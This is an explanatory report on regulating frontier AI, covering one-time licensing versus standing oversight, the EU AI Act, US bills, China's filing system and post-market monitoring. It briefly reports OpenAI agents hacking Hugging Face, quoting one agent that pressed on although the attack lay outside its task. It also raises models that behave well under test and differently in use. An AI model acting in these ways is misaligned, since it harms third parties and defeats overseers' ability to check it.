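# Adaptive regulation and standing oversight of frontier AI

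## One-time approval, standing oversight and alignment as risk management

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them, such as chatbots, coding tools and agents that carry out long tasks on their own. A state that wants such a system to be safe can examine it once, before release, or set up a regulator to monitor the system and its developer for as long as anyone uses it. States face similar choices with medicines, banks and aircraft. The choice is harder with AI because people disagree about whether any single check could ever show that a system is safe.

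The disagreement is about alignment, which *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) defines as the goal of ensuring that AI systems act in accordance with human values. Other writers define it by a user's intentions or instructions instead. The choice matters because a system can follow an instruction exactly and still do something its user would have hated. A failure of alignment is called misalignment. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR, which evaluates AI systems, classed the attack as a misalignment incident. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

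### A problem to solve or a risk to manage

Some people see alignment as a problem with a solution. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) holds that AI could cause human extinction and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone solves the alignment problem. MIRI's Malo Bourgon told the US Senate that the institute still hoped alignment was solvable in principle, though perhaps only after several generations of research.

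A solution of that kind would give a state something definite to certify. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI as one way to reach it. Engineers would write a model of the world in which the system acts and a specification of what counts as safe there. A verifier would then check the system against both and produce a quantitative guarantee. Großmann replies that the guarantee is only as good as the specification and the world model, and that an accurate model of an open, changing environment is a lot to assume.

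The rival view treats misalignment the way safety engineers treat other hazards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes risk management as the set of activities that eliminate a risk or reduce its likelihood and severity to an acceptable level. An organisation decides how much risk it will accept, identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each outcome would be, judges the results against its own criteria and reduces any risk that doesn't meet them. It then keeps monitoring and repeats the process. On this view, keeping AI systems to their intended aims is a continuing task, with no final solution that anyone could certify. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) calls it a "governance challenge" that lasts as long as the system operates.

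Großmann makes the fullest case for this second view, arguing that people disagree about values, their values change, and widespread use of AI may itself change them, so a certificate would measure a system against outdated values. Alignment is also hard to verify. Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Agarwal that deciding whether a simple feed-forward network has a given non-trivial alignment property across all its inputs is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the network grows. For architectures that can run any computation, the question is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer it in every case. A finite number of tests also cannot certify such a property when the range of possible inputs is unlimited.

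These are worst-case results, and Großmann grants that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. The proofs rule out a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use, but they still allow certificates for narrow properties in narrow settings. Scale is a more practical worry. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a hundred times a day if people use it a hundred million times a day.

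Großmann's last argument is that a system made up of aligned agents may not itself be aligned. In one experiment by Shen and colleagues, teams of agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethical criteria, although the underlying models had all received the same training in ethical principles. The evidence for this argument is thinner because, as Großmann concedes, no study of this kind established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

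If some misalignment will always remain, someone has to decide how much is tolerable. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) compares the task to building a playground, where children will fall, so the builder keeps the heights low and the ground soft. The paper argues that misalignment is acceptable when the remaining risk of harm is limited and justified and when its assessment stays open to change. This argument is meant for robots that keep learning after they leave the factory, whereas developers usually keep a frontier model's internal parameters fixed between versions. But it applies to frontier models more than this difference suggests. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways a released model can gain abilities while the model itself hardly changes: customers train it further on their own data, users find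 better prompts, and developers connect it to new tools.

The two camps disagree less about present facts than their slogans suggest, since MIRI also thinks nobody is close to solving alignment. Doubt about testing can also be a reason to hold back, rather than to release systems and monitor them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls steering fully automated AI research a "wicked problem", with no clear way to test safeguards fully before putting them into effect, and concludes that nobody should attempt such research under competitive pressure. Risk management for frontier AI is also not yet fully developed. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI-specific risk management standards predate frontier systems and that the underlying science lacks a stable consensus. Neither view by itself answers what a state would owe its citizens if the risk never ends.

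### Before release, during use, after harm

A state can act at three points, and each has its own vocabulary.

Before release, a regulator can require a licence or a certificate. A licence is legal permission that a developer must have to train or release a system. Certification is a finding by a public body, an independent assessor or, in some cases, the developer that a system met stated requirements when it was assessed. EU law calls this procedure conformity assessment, which *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements.

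Once a system is in use, the company does much of the monitoring. Post-market monitoring is the provider's systematic collection of data on how its system performs, to identify any need for prompt correction. (In the Act, the provider is the body that develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the body that uses a system.) Market surveillance is done by public authorities, who check products already on the market and enforce the rules on them. Under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance (European Union, 2024), its purposes are to ensure that products comply with EU product law and to protect the public interest which that law covers. Supervision reaches further into the company, because supervisors, such as bank supervisors, have broad access to a firm's information and discretion to act on it. They can therefore examine how the firm runs itself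 as well as what it sells.

After harm occurs, the state can impose penalties, order the system withdrawn, or let victims sue. Liability can also back up the earlier checks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch*, a post by a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggests holding developers liable for some harms even when they have met every licensing requirement, so that licensing does not become a "tick box" exercise.

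Standing oversight is regulation by a permanent body that keeps gathering information and can act at any time. Adaptive regulation includes advance plans to collect evidence and revise its own rules. A state can have standing oversight without adaptive regulation. For example, an inspector may visit every week for twenty years and enforce a rulebook that nobody has updated. In their pure forms, one-time approval and standing oversight compare as follows.

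| | One-time approval | Standing oversight |
|---|---|---|
| What is examined | One version of a system, against stated requirements | The system in use, later changes to it, and the developer's conduct |
| When | Before release, and perhaps again after a major change | For as long as the system is in use |
| By whom | A licensing authority, an independent assessor or the developer | A permanent public body, which also draws on the developer's monitoring |
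| On what evidence | Test results and documents from before release | Data from use, incident reports, inspections and repeated tests |
| When the duty ends | When the approval is granted | When the system goes out of use |

Most real regimes combine one-time approval with standing oversight. Anderljung and colleagues observe that air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking all tend to require permission at the start, regular reports to the government afterwards, and compliance with safety rules throughout. A bank in the EU needs a licence to operate, and its supervisor can revoke it under certain conditions. The licence is therefore part of the oversight, because the bank's permission continues to depend on its behaviour.

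### The 2023 proposal for frontier models

Anderljung and colleagues proposed a mixture of this sort for frontier AI. Their white paper had 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data, which people can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition deliberately included models that only might be dangerous, because nobody could reliably predict which models would have such capabilities and precautions had to start before anyone knew.

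They saw three difficulties. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, during development or after release. Preventing misuse of a released model is an evolving contest with users who look for ways around its safeguards. Models can also spread beyond their developer's control. Within a week of Meta's announcement of LLaMA in February 2023, users had posted the model's parameters online in breach of Meta's terms. Spread is a reason to act early, because regulators can't recall files that have already been copied. The other two difficulties are reasons to keep monitoring models after release, because some capabilities and forms of misuse will emerge only then.

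The proposal had three building blocks: safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers were doing, and means of enforcing the standards. The paper described three increasingly strict forms of enforcement. The first was voluntary certification, which the authors thought unlikely to be enough. The second was a supervisory authority that could demand information, inspect sites, impose fines and, in bad cases, deny a company access to the market. Such an authority penalises breaches after they happen, so the third was a licence, which developers would need before deploying a frontier model widely. Developing one might also require a licence, because a model could be stolen or used internally before release. A developer would keep its deployment licence only while it met the safety standards, which included repeating a lighter risk assessment regularly after release, for example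 every three months, and being able to withdraw a model at short notice.

The paper supports licensing only for the highest-risk activities, and says the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have dangerous capabilities. It also warns that early rules might lock in a poor understanding of the technology, that regulation could strengthen the companies already in the lead, and that a regulator without enough expertise would be prone to regulatory capture, serving the firms it regulates over the public. The *Paper launch* post is blunter about capture, saying that industry voices were already prominent in the debate and had a clear conflict of interest. The paper argues for licensing by analogy with other industries, and had no results to report because no state had tried licensing a frontier model.

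### The two tracks of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, has one track for AI systems, based on their use, and another for general-purpose AI models, whatever their eventual use. For systems, the European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four levels of risk, with banned practices at the top. High-risk systems come next. These are systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications or rating credit, and safety components of regulated products, such as surgical robots. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement on this track, although they have little to enforce yet. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products, a delay meant to allow technical standards to be ready first.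 On the other track, general-purpose models with systemic risk carry extra duties. This category is based on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the bar rises as those models improve. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The office sent its first formal requests three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Act defines conformity assessment for high-risk systems only, so a general-purpose model as such never receives a conformity certificate. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the AI Office also supervises AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the provider of the underlying model,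 with some exceptions. Normally, the AI Office would supervise a model developer's own chatbot, and a national authority would supervise a recruitment tool that an unrelated firm builds on the same model.

The Act states the duties of model providers in general terms, and the Code of Practice fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the last is relevant only to models with systemic risk. The code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that providers can adhere to it to show compliance with the Act's binding duties. The page lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter,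 and Meta is not listed.

A signatory to the safety chapter commits to a process very like the risk-management cycle. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the provider identifies systemic risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and reduces them if they are not. It must complete a full round before putting the model on the market, and another whenever its grounds for calling the risks acceptable no longer hold. Companies that don't sign must prove compliance another way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's point by point. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they should expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the Act's duties would still apply to them and they would have to show compliance another way.

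## Approval before release: licences and certificates

Proposals to license frontier AI often borrow from the regulation of medicines. In 2023, the psychologist Gary Marcus told Congress that AI needed something like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, complain that most such comparisons rely on vague metaphors, and they set out what the FDA actually does, which they call approval regulation. The regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. Firms run the required tests because they can't sell the product otherwise, and the regulator can use the results to justify a refusal. A 2023 US executive order required AI developers to report some test results to the government, but gave no official a veto based on them.

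### The steps of a medicines approval

The first step is to define the product. For a drug, this is usually a molecule, and US law names categories for it, such as "investigational new drug". The definition determines when the duties begin and which firm has them. It also lets the regulator pool evidence from thousands of patients, because they all took the same molecule.

Next, the firm tests the molecule on animals and then on people, usually starting with healthy volunteers to look for basic toxicity (Phase I) and moving on to patients to see whether the drug is safe and works (Phases II and III). The regulator follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the firm. When the trials end, the firm submits a huge dossier of trial results and manufacturing data, and the regulator decides whether to allow the drug onto the market.

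Approval often has conditions. The regulator may require more trials, and the firm must report side effects. The regulator can also change the label later or take the drug off the market, which matters because some harms appear only after approval. But a firm that already has approval has much less reason to hurry, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the conditions can work badly. They cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later firms had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

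### Why people want licences

A licence shifts the burden of proof from the state to the developer. Without one, officials who want to stop a release must show that the system is dangerous, even though the developer holds most of the evidence. With one, the developer must show that the system is acceptable before releasing it, and bears the consequences of any delay. A bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward in 2026 would leave the burden with the state. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of the bill, private verifiers would test the most powerful models, and if one of them found a product too dangerous to release, an attorney general could ask a court to intervene.

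The other attraction is that regulators can act before harm occurs. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, traces support for licensing to a worry that some harms could be too severe to leave to rules such as liability, which apply only after the damage. The argument is strongest for irreversible harms, and it no longer depends entirely on speculation about future models. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues for mandatory vetting in the United States and accepts that catastrophic harm from AI is still theoretical, but points out that the capabilities that could cause it, especially in hacking, already exist.

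Requiring approval also changes what firms do long before any decision. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a regulator usually sets a higher bar for launching a product than the firm would set for itself, so firms test more than they otherwise would. Most of the system's cost comes from those tests rather than from the decision. Even profitable drug companies have a reason to behave well in front of the regulator, because their future profits depend on new approvals. Frontier developers release new models much more often than drug companies release new drugs, so they might have a stronger incentive both to behave well and to win the regulator over.

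Like Anderljung and colleagues, Smith worries that licensing could entrench the leading companies. An overly complex regime could halt progress unnecessarily, while one with loopholes or an incompetent agency could miss the threats it was meant to catch. Mandatory review also delays harmless models along with dangerous ones, so the public has to wait for their benefits.

### What the licence would cover

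Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, divides frontier AI development into three stages: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. A state could license each stage. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres in which OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. A state could instead issue one licence at the start, with conditions that cover the whole process. Or it could license only deployment, but refuse a licence to a developer that had trained its model carelessly.

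This last design checks the model after training, which is too late if somebody has already stolen it. Smith's licences would therefore require secure facilities and hardware, controls on access to the model's parameters, and precautions against insiders. They would also require evaluations during training, before deployment and continuously afterwards, and monitoring of a deployed model's inputs and outputs, so they would provide standing oversight as well as initial approval.

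ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is a more restrictive plan, from a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. It too has three licences:

- A training licence, for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual steps of arithmetic in a computation). The developer would have to present plans for reducing risks, including a procedure for shutting the system down.
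- A compute licence, for data centres and cloud services that can perform more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. They would have to track their hardware and know who their customers were.
- An application licence, for developers who build on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless the application significantly increased the model's capabilities.

A data centre just large enough to need a compute licence would take 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years at full speed, to finish the smallest training run that would need a training licence. The compute licence would therefore cover many sites that could not train a frontier model in any useful time by themselves. One reason to cover them is that a developer could split a large run between several smaller sites.

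ControlAI would also ban some AI systems regardless of size, including any that surpassed human intelligence in general tasks and any without a safety case, meaning a robust argument that the system would not use its dangerous capabilities. It would also forbid AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Read literally, this last rule would ban a coding assistant that helped engineers build the next model, so a regulator would have to decide what counts as ordinary software work. Under the plan, a board would define thresholds and could order a shutdown, but the plan does not specify what evidence would be enough for a safety case, which is the hardest part of any approval.

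### American bills

The US government already reviews some models before release, under a voluntary framework that came from a June 2026 executive order. Outsiders know little about the standards it uses. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that the administration reportedly completed the framework in August but declined to publish it. That month, five Democratic senators demanded answers about the administration's standards for judging a model's risk to national security. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, calls these standards "opaque".

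Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to the date on his press release (Targeted News Service). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it as a full licensing regime, in which advanced models would need approval from a new Commerce Department regulator before release. They think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, so the regulator's decisions would depend partly on those organisations' competence and continued independence.

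Two rival bills share the same basic structure: a new regulator, evaluations and a power to block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verifiers, but has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal deployment and before release. None of the three bills is law. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

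Other members of Congress would require permission even earlier. The Ban Superintelligence Act would require laboratories to get a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before working on "advanced" AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). The department would decide what counted as advanced and could change the threshold as the technology changed. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's AI Risk Evaluation Act would postpone the choice by requiring a detailed recommendation to Congress within 360 days, which could include licensing, certification or "adaptive governance" (MIRI, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*).

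A compulsory test amounts to a licence only if a model cannot be released without approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that one proposed US framework would require every frontier model to be evaluated by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but would not let CAISI block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Under a true licence, an understaffed regulator would instead delay releases. Governments under pressure from industry may find those delays harder to tolerate than the release of an unexamined model, so the rule for missed deadlines deserves as much attention as the test itself.

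### China's filing system

China has had a working approval system for public chatbots since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. Article 17 requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China and its provincial offices review each filing and test the service, and providers don't normally launch to the public until they have a filing number. A company that builds an application on a model that has already been through this process can usually complete a simpler local registration, much as ControlAI proposes for its third licence.

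The administration had counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024, 238 of them new that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Many of these services are small or specialised, so the totals don't mean that China has hundreds of frontier models. But the filings show that a state can check many AI products before release without closing down its industry.

The 2024 technical standard TC260-003 lists 31 kinds of risk in training data and outputs, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. To test a service, the provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The last requirement is sensible because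 a chatbot could otherwise pass by refusing everything.

With a pass mark of 90%, a service can give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 test questions and still pass. This may be tolerable for offensive text but would make no sense for instructions for a biological weapon. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover internal deployment. China's experience is good evidence that approval is administratively possible, but weaker evidence that it can catch the severe and unfamiliar dangers that American and European proposals target, because China's system mainly tests for other things.

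### Where the medicines model fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell object mainly that approval regulation depends on conditions that medicine has built up over a century and that frontier AI mostly lacks. They say this does not prove that approval regulation of frontier AI is impossible.

The product is hard to define because a model's risks can change as customers adapt it. Regulators would have to decide which changes made a new product and how far evidence about one version applied to another. Medicine avoids the second problem because a drug's molecule stays the same after approval. Sometimes the deployer makes the important decisions, but it may have less expertise than the developer and no access to the developer's private information. If the developer has published the model's parameters, the regulator may not even know who the deployers are.

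An unapproved drug is usually harmless in storage, but somebody could steal an unapproved AI model and run it. Carpenter and Ezell, like Smith, therefore consider whether approval should be required for a large training run or even for operating a large data centre. Strict rules in one country might also drive development to another with looser rules, and harm from a model there could still spread back. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common minimum standards between countries would matter far more for AI than for medicines.

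Carpenter and Ezell also raise an objection about uncertainty. A regulator assessing a new drug knows to look for liver damage, knows how to measure it, and can estimate how often it will occur. For frontier AI, people may be able to list some possible harms without being able to estimate their probabilities, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, to financial regulators' stress tests. Such tests are biased towards scenarios that people have already imagined. They point out that some stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

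Finally, the regulator has to know who is building which models and whether the tests took place. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks give them hundreds or thousands of indicators every quarter. Nothing comparable existed for AI developers when Carpenter and Ezell wrote. But they point out that frontier training runs use so much computing power that data-centre operators may be able to detect them, and that the cost may keep the number of developers small enough to monitor. Training methods that need less computing power would weaken both advantages.

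They consider two of these difficulties the most serious. One is enforcing the testing requirements and the restrictions on development. The other is the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, which they think may matter most. A regulator can fix the enforcement problem with money, staff and legal powers, but money helps with the lack of indicators only if scientists find something reliable to measure.

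They see value in starting with registration, incident reporting and better testing, and learning from those whether approval could work, though they don't recommend a particular regime and expect any good one to combine several kinds of regulation. The history of medicines gives this approach some support. A 1906 US law let the government inspect drugs on the market and remove them, but gave it no veto over new ones. The US required review before sale from the 1930s and proof of effectiveness only from 1962, after advances in pharmacology and statistics and after particular crises.

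Relying on crises to teach regulators is awkward for this argument, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge. Learning by experience works when mistakes are small enough to recover from, but if the worst AI risks materialised, Carpenter and Ezell write, the conditions might be hard to escape. Someone who takes those risks seriously could accept all their points about how badly licensing fits AI and still prefer an imperfect licence now, because even a crude veto would let a regulator block a release.

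### What a passed test shows

Some of the uncertainty is statistical. Suppose a regulator runs 10,000 independent trials of a system and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For large *n* this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 10,000 trials without a failure support the statement that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. If the rate were any higher, the trials would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

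If people use the system 100 million times a day, an upper limit of 3 failures in 10,000 uses allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The real number could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show whether it is. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, the regulator would need 300 million trials without a failure, equal to three days of actual use.

The calculation also overstates what the test shows. It assumes that the trials are independent, and test questions rarely are. If 10,000 prompts are 50 scenarios in different wordings, the regulator may have learned little more than 50 trials would show, and the upper limit would then be around 6%. The calculation also assumes that use will resemble the tests. Users do things that testers never thought of, and some deliberately look for prompts that make the system fail. Carpenter and Ezell raise the further possibility that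 training might teach an advanced model to behave well under test and differently in use. More trials of the same kind would not reveal this.

Drug trials also cannot rule out rare harms. A trial of 3,000 patients with no case of liver failure leaves open a rate of up to 1 in 1,000, which would mean a thousand cases among a million users. Regulators approve drugs anyway, partly because the known benefits can outweigh a small unknown risk, and partly because doctors prescribe a new drug gradually and report the results. But an AI developer can release a new model to all of its customers on the same day. Every copy also has the same weaknesses, so a trick that one user discovers will work for the rest.

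How much these failure rates matter depends on the harm a failure could do. Thirty thousand rude answers a day might be acceptable, but even a limit of one failure a day is useless as a guarantee if that failure could help somebody cause a mass-casualty attack. For dangers of that kind, regulators can learn more by testing what a model can do. If an evaluator gets it to carry out a serious cyberattack even once, the regulator has good reason to refuse a licence or insist on stronger safeguards. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, since a more skilful evaluator might have succeeded. Approvals therefore deserve less confidence than refusals, and a veto is most useful for stopping models that tests have already shown to be dangerous.

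This is a particular problem for Smith's proposal. He would make a deployment licence conditional on showing that the model would behave safely, but he also describes the science of AI evaluation as in its infancy. These positions are compatible if "showing" means meeting an agreed standard of evidence. The licence would then certify that the developer had searched thoroughly for problems, using the best methods available, and fixed those it found. That would be useful, but it would be much weaker evidence of how the system will behave than of the developer's diligence.

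### Approval for a product that changes

Even a perfect test would cover only the version of the system that was tested. The EU AI Act addresses this in two ways, both for high-risk systems. The first is to require a new conformity assessment when a system changes substantially.

Under Article 43, providers carry out these assessments themselves for most of the listed uses, including hiring, exams and credit. Providers of biometric systems may do so only if they have fully applied the relevant standards or specifications. Otherwise they must go to an independent assessor approved by a national authority. AI inside a regulated product goes through the procedure that already applies to the product. So in most cases no public authority can veto a release as the FDA can, and an authority may see the evidence only if it asks for it later. Aviation regulators similarly delegate part of aircraft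 certification to manufacturers, but they choose what to delegate.

A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. If somebody else makes the change, such as a customer who turns a general chatbot into a tool for rejecting job applicants, that person can legally become the provider and take on its duties. This partly resolves Carpenter and Ezell's problem of who is responsible. But the definition doesn't settle whether a particular update will affect compliance, and the provider, which would have to pay for a new assessment, makes the first judgement.

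American legislators have used similar language. In the version of the FRONTIER Act that *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains, one duty to publish applies when a developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Developers often update frontier models in steps that can each look minor, so the reach of this duty would depend heavily on what "substantially" means. A developer might make twenty small changes in a year, none of which counted as substantial, although the final model behaved quite differently from the first.

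The Act also lets providers get some changes approved in advance. If a system continues to learn after release, the provider can describe the expected changes in the technical documentation at the first assessment, and those changes will not count as substantial modifications. The FDA has a more developed version for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it a clear legal basis in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

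Such a plan has three parts. The manufacturer first describes the modifications it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for making them, which includes the data it will use, how it will retrain the software, what performance the new version must reach and how it will deliver the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. A company whose software looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner and promise not to release any version that misses more strokes than the old one. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without another application. A change outside the plan will generally need a new application if it is significant enough that it would have needed one without a plan.

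Under this compromise, the regulator approves a procedure for changing the product as well as the product itself. It works best when the manufacturer can specify the changes narrowly. A frontier developer could write such a plan for a new content filter, or for regular retraining to resist known attacks. It could not easily write one for its next generation of models, because nobody can predict what capabilities those models will have. It might instead agree to return to the regulator whenever a model's score on a test for dangerous capabilities passed a fixed level, though the plan's value would then depend on how well the test detected those capabilities.

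Either device can move a certificate closer to standing oversight. Certificates from outside assessors under the AI Act also expire, after four years for systems in the listed areas and five for those linked to regulated products, and the assessor can suspend or withdraw them earlier. But a four-year expiry date is a weak check on a technology that changes every few months. Standing oversight begins when approval depends on evidence from use, someone outside the company examines that evidence, and the authority can reopen the approval without waiting for the company to announce a change. Smith's licence would come close to meeting these conditions. Article 43 does not by itself, and a change control plan does so only if the regulator inspects what the manufacturer has done under it.

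Both devices also apply only when somebody changes the system. When a user posts a new way round a model's safeguards, the developer has not modified the model, so no rule about modifications applies.

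## Monitoring systems after release

An AI system can go wrong after release even if nobody has modified it, so someone has to watch for problems. The AI Act leaves most of this work to the provider, through post-market monitoring, while public authorities check separately through market surveillance. The provider sees far more of what happens in use than the authorities do, but it also has the most to lose from reporting problems.

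### From a complaint to the regulator

If a retailer uses another company's software to rank job applicants, the Act treats the retailer as the deployer, the software company as the provider and the software as a high-risk system. Under *Article 26*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, the retailer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. If managers notice that the software keeps ranking older women last, and think this may threaten applicants' rights, the retailer must stop using it and promptly tell the provider and the market surveillance authority. The retailer must also tell applicants that it uses the system, so that rejected applicants know about the software if they want to complain.

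The provider then has to work out what went wrong. One shop's rejections may be too few to show a pattern, so the provider would want to compare them with data from other customers. If it has reason to think the system breaches the Act, Article 20 requires it to fix, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately, and to tell its distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authority and any outside assessor that certified the system. The provider should also add what it learns to its risk file, because Article 9 requires providers to reassess risks in light of monitoring data throughout a system's life.

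The authority can also start an inquiry itself. *Article 74* entitles it to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system, as far as its task requires. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and if checks of the documents and data have proved insufficient. National authorities can investigate jointly with each other or with the Commission when a type of system presents a serious risk in several countries. Under *Article 75*, the AI Office supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

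None of these articles requires the provider to send its monitoring results to the authority routinely. The authority learns of a problem when somebody reports a risk or a serious incident, when the provider announces a correction, or when the authority itself asks the right question. A fault that the provider overlooked or thought minor could stay in its files for years.

### What Article 72 requires

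The first paragraph of Article 72, which governs the provider's part of this process, requires a documented monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. The maker of a surgical robot should therefore do more than the maker of a program that scores school exams. The provider is the first to judge what is proportionate.

The second paragraph requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse relevant data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, so the provider can't just wait for complaints. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

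Where relevant, the analysis must include interaction with other AI systems. For example, many job applicants now write their applications with a chatbot, and ranking software might come to favour one chatbot's style even if both systems passed their own tests. The provision exempts sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement bodies, so providers have less information about some of the uses that most affect people's liberty.

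The third paragraph requires a written monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation, so an authority can ask for the plan and compare it with what the provider did. The original Act told the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026. The 2026 amendment replaced that requirement with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin. Guidance gives providers more freedom to suit the plan to the product, but it also makes plans harder to compare and makes it harder for an authority to show that a thin plan breaks the law.

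The last paragraph lets providers avoid duplicate monitoring plans. If other EU product law already requires a plan, as it does for medical devices, the provider can add the AI Act's elements to it, provided the protection is equivalent. Some financial institutions have the same option for systems such as credit scoring.

### Frontier models under the Code of Practice

Article 72 covers high-risk systems, so it does not apply to a general-purpose model as such. The detailed monitoring duties for frontier models are in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A company that has signed this chapter must keep gathering information about what its model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has, to check whether a risk that was acceptable at release is still acceptable. If the company runs its own chatbot or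 agent on the model, it must monitor the model there too.

The chapter lists eleven example methods, which the company must take into account, though it need not use all of them. Outsiders could do some of them, such as searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Others depend on the developer's access, such as analysing logs of the model's inputs and outputs, or reading the hidden chain of thought that a model writes before it answers. Between full assessments, the company also runs lighter tests at points set in advance, for example after a certain time or when more people gain access.

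Companies must also give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If a model only refuses, evaluators can't tell whether it lacks a dangerous ability or is declining to use it, and users who get past the safeguards could use any such ability it has. The company may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed conditions, and it normally may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days. But the company chooses the evaluators using its own published criteria, and it doesn't have to provide this access for a model that counts as no riskier than one already shown to be safe.

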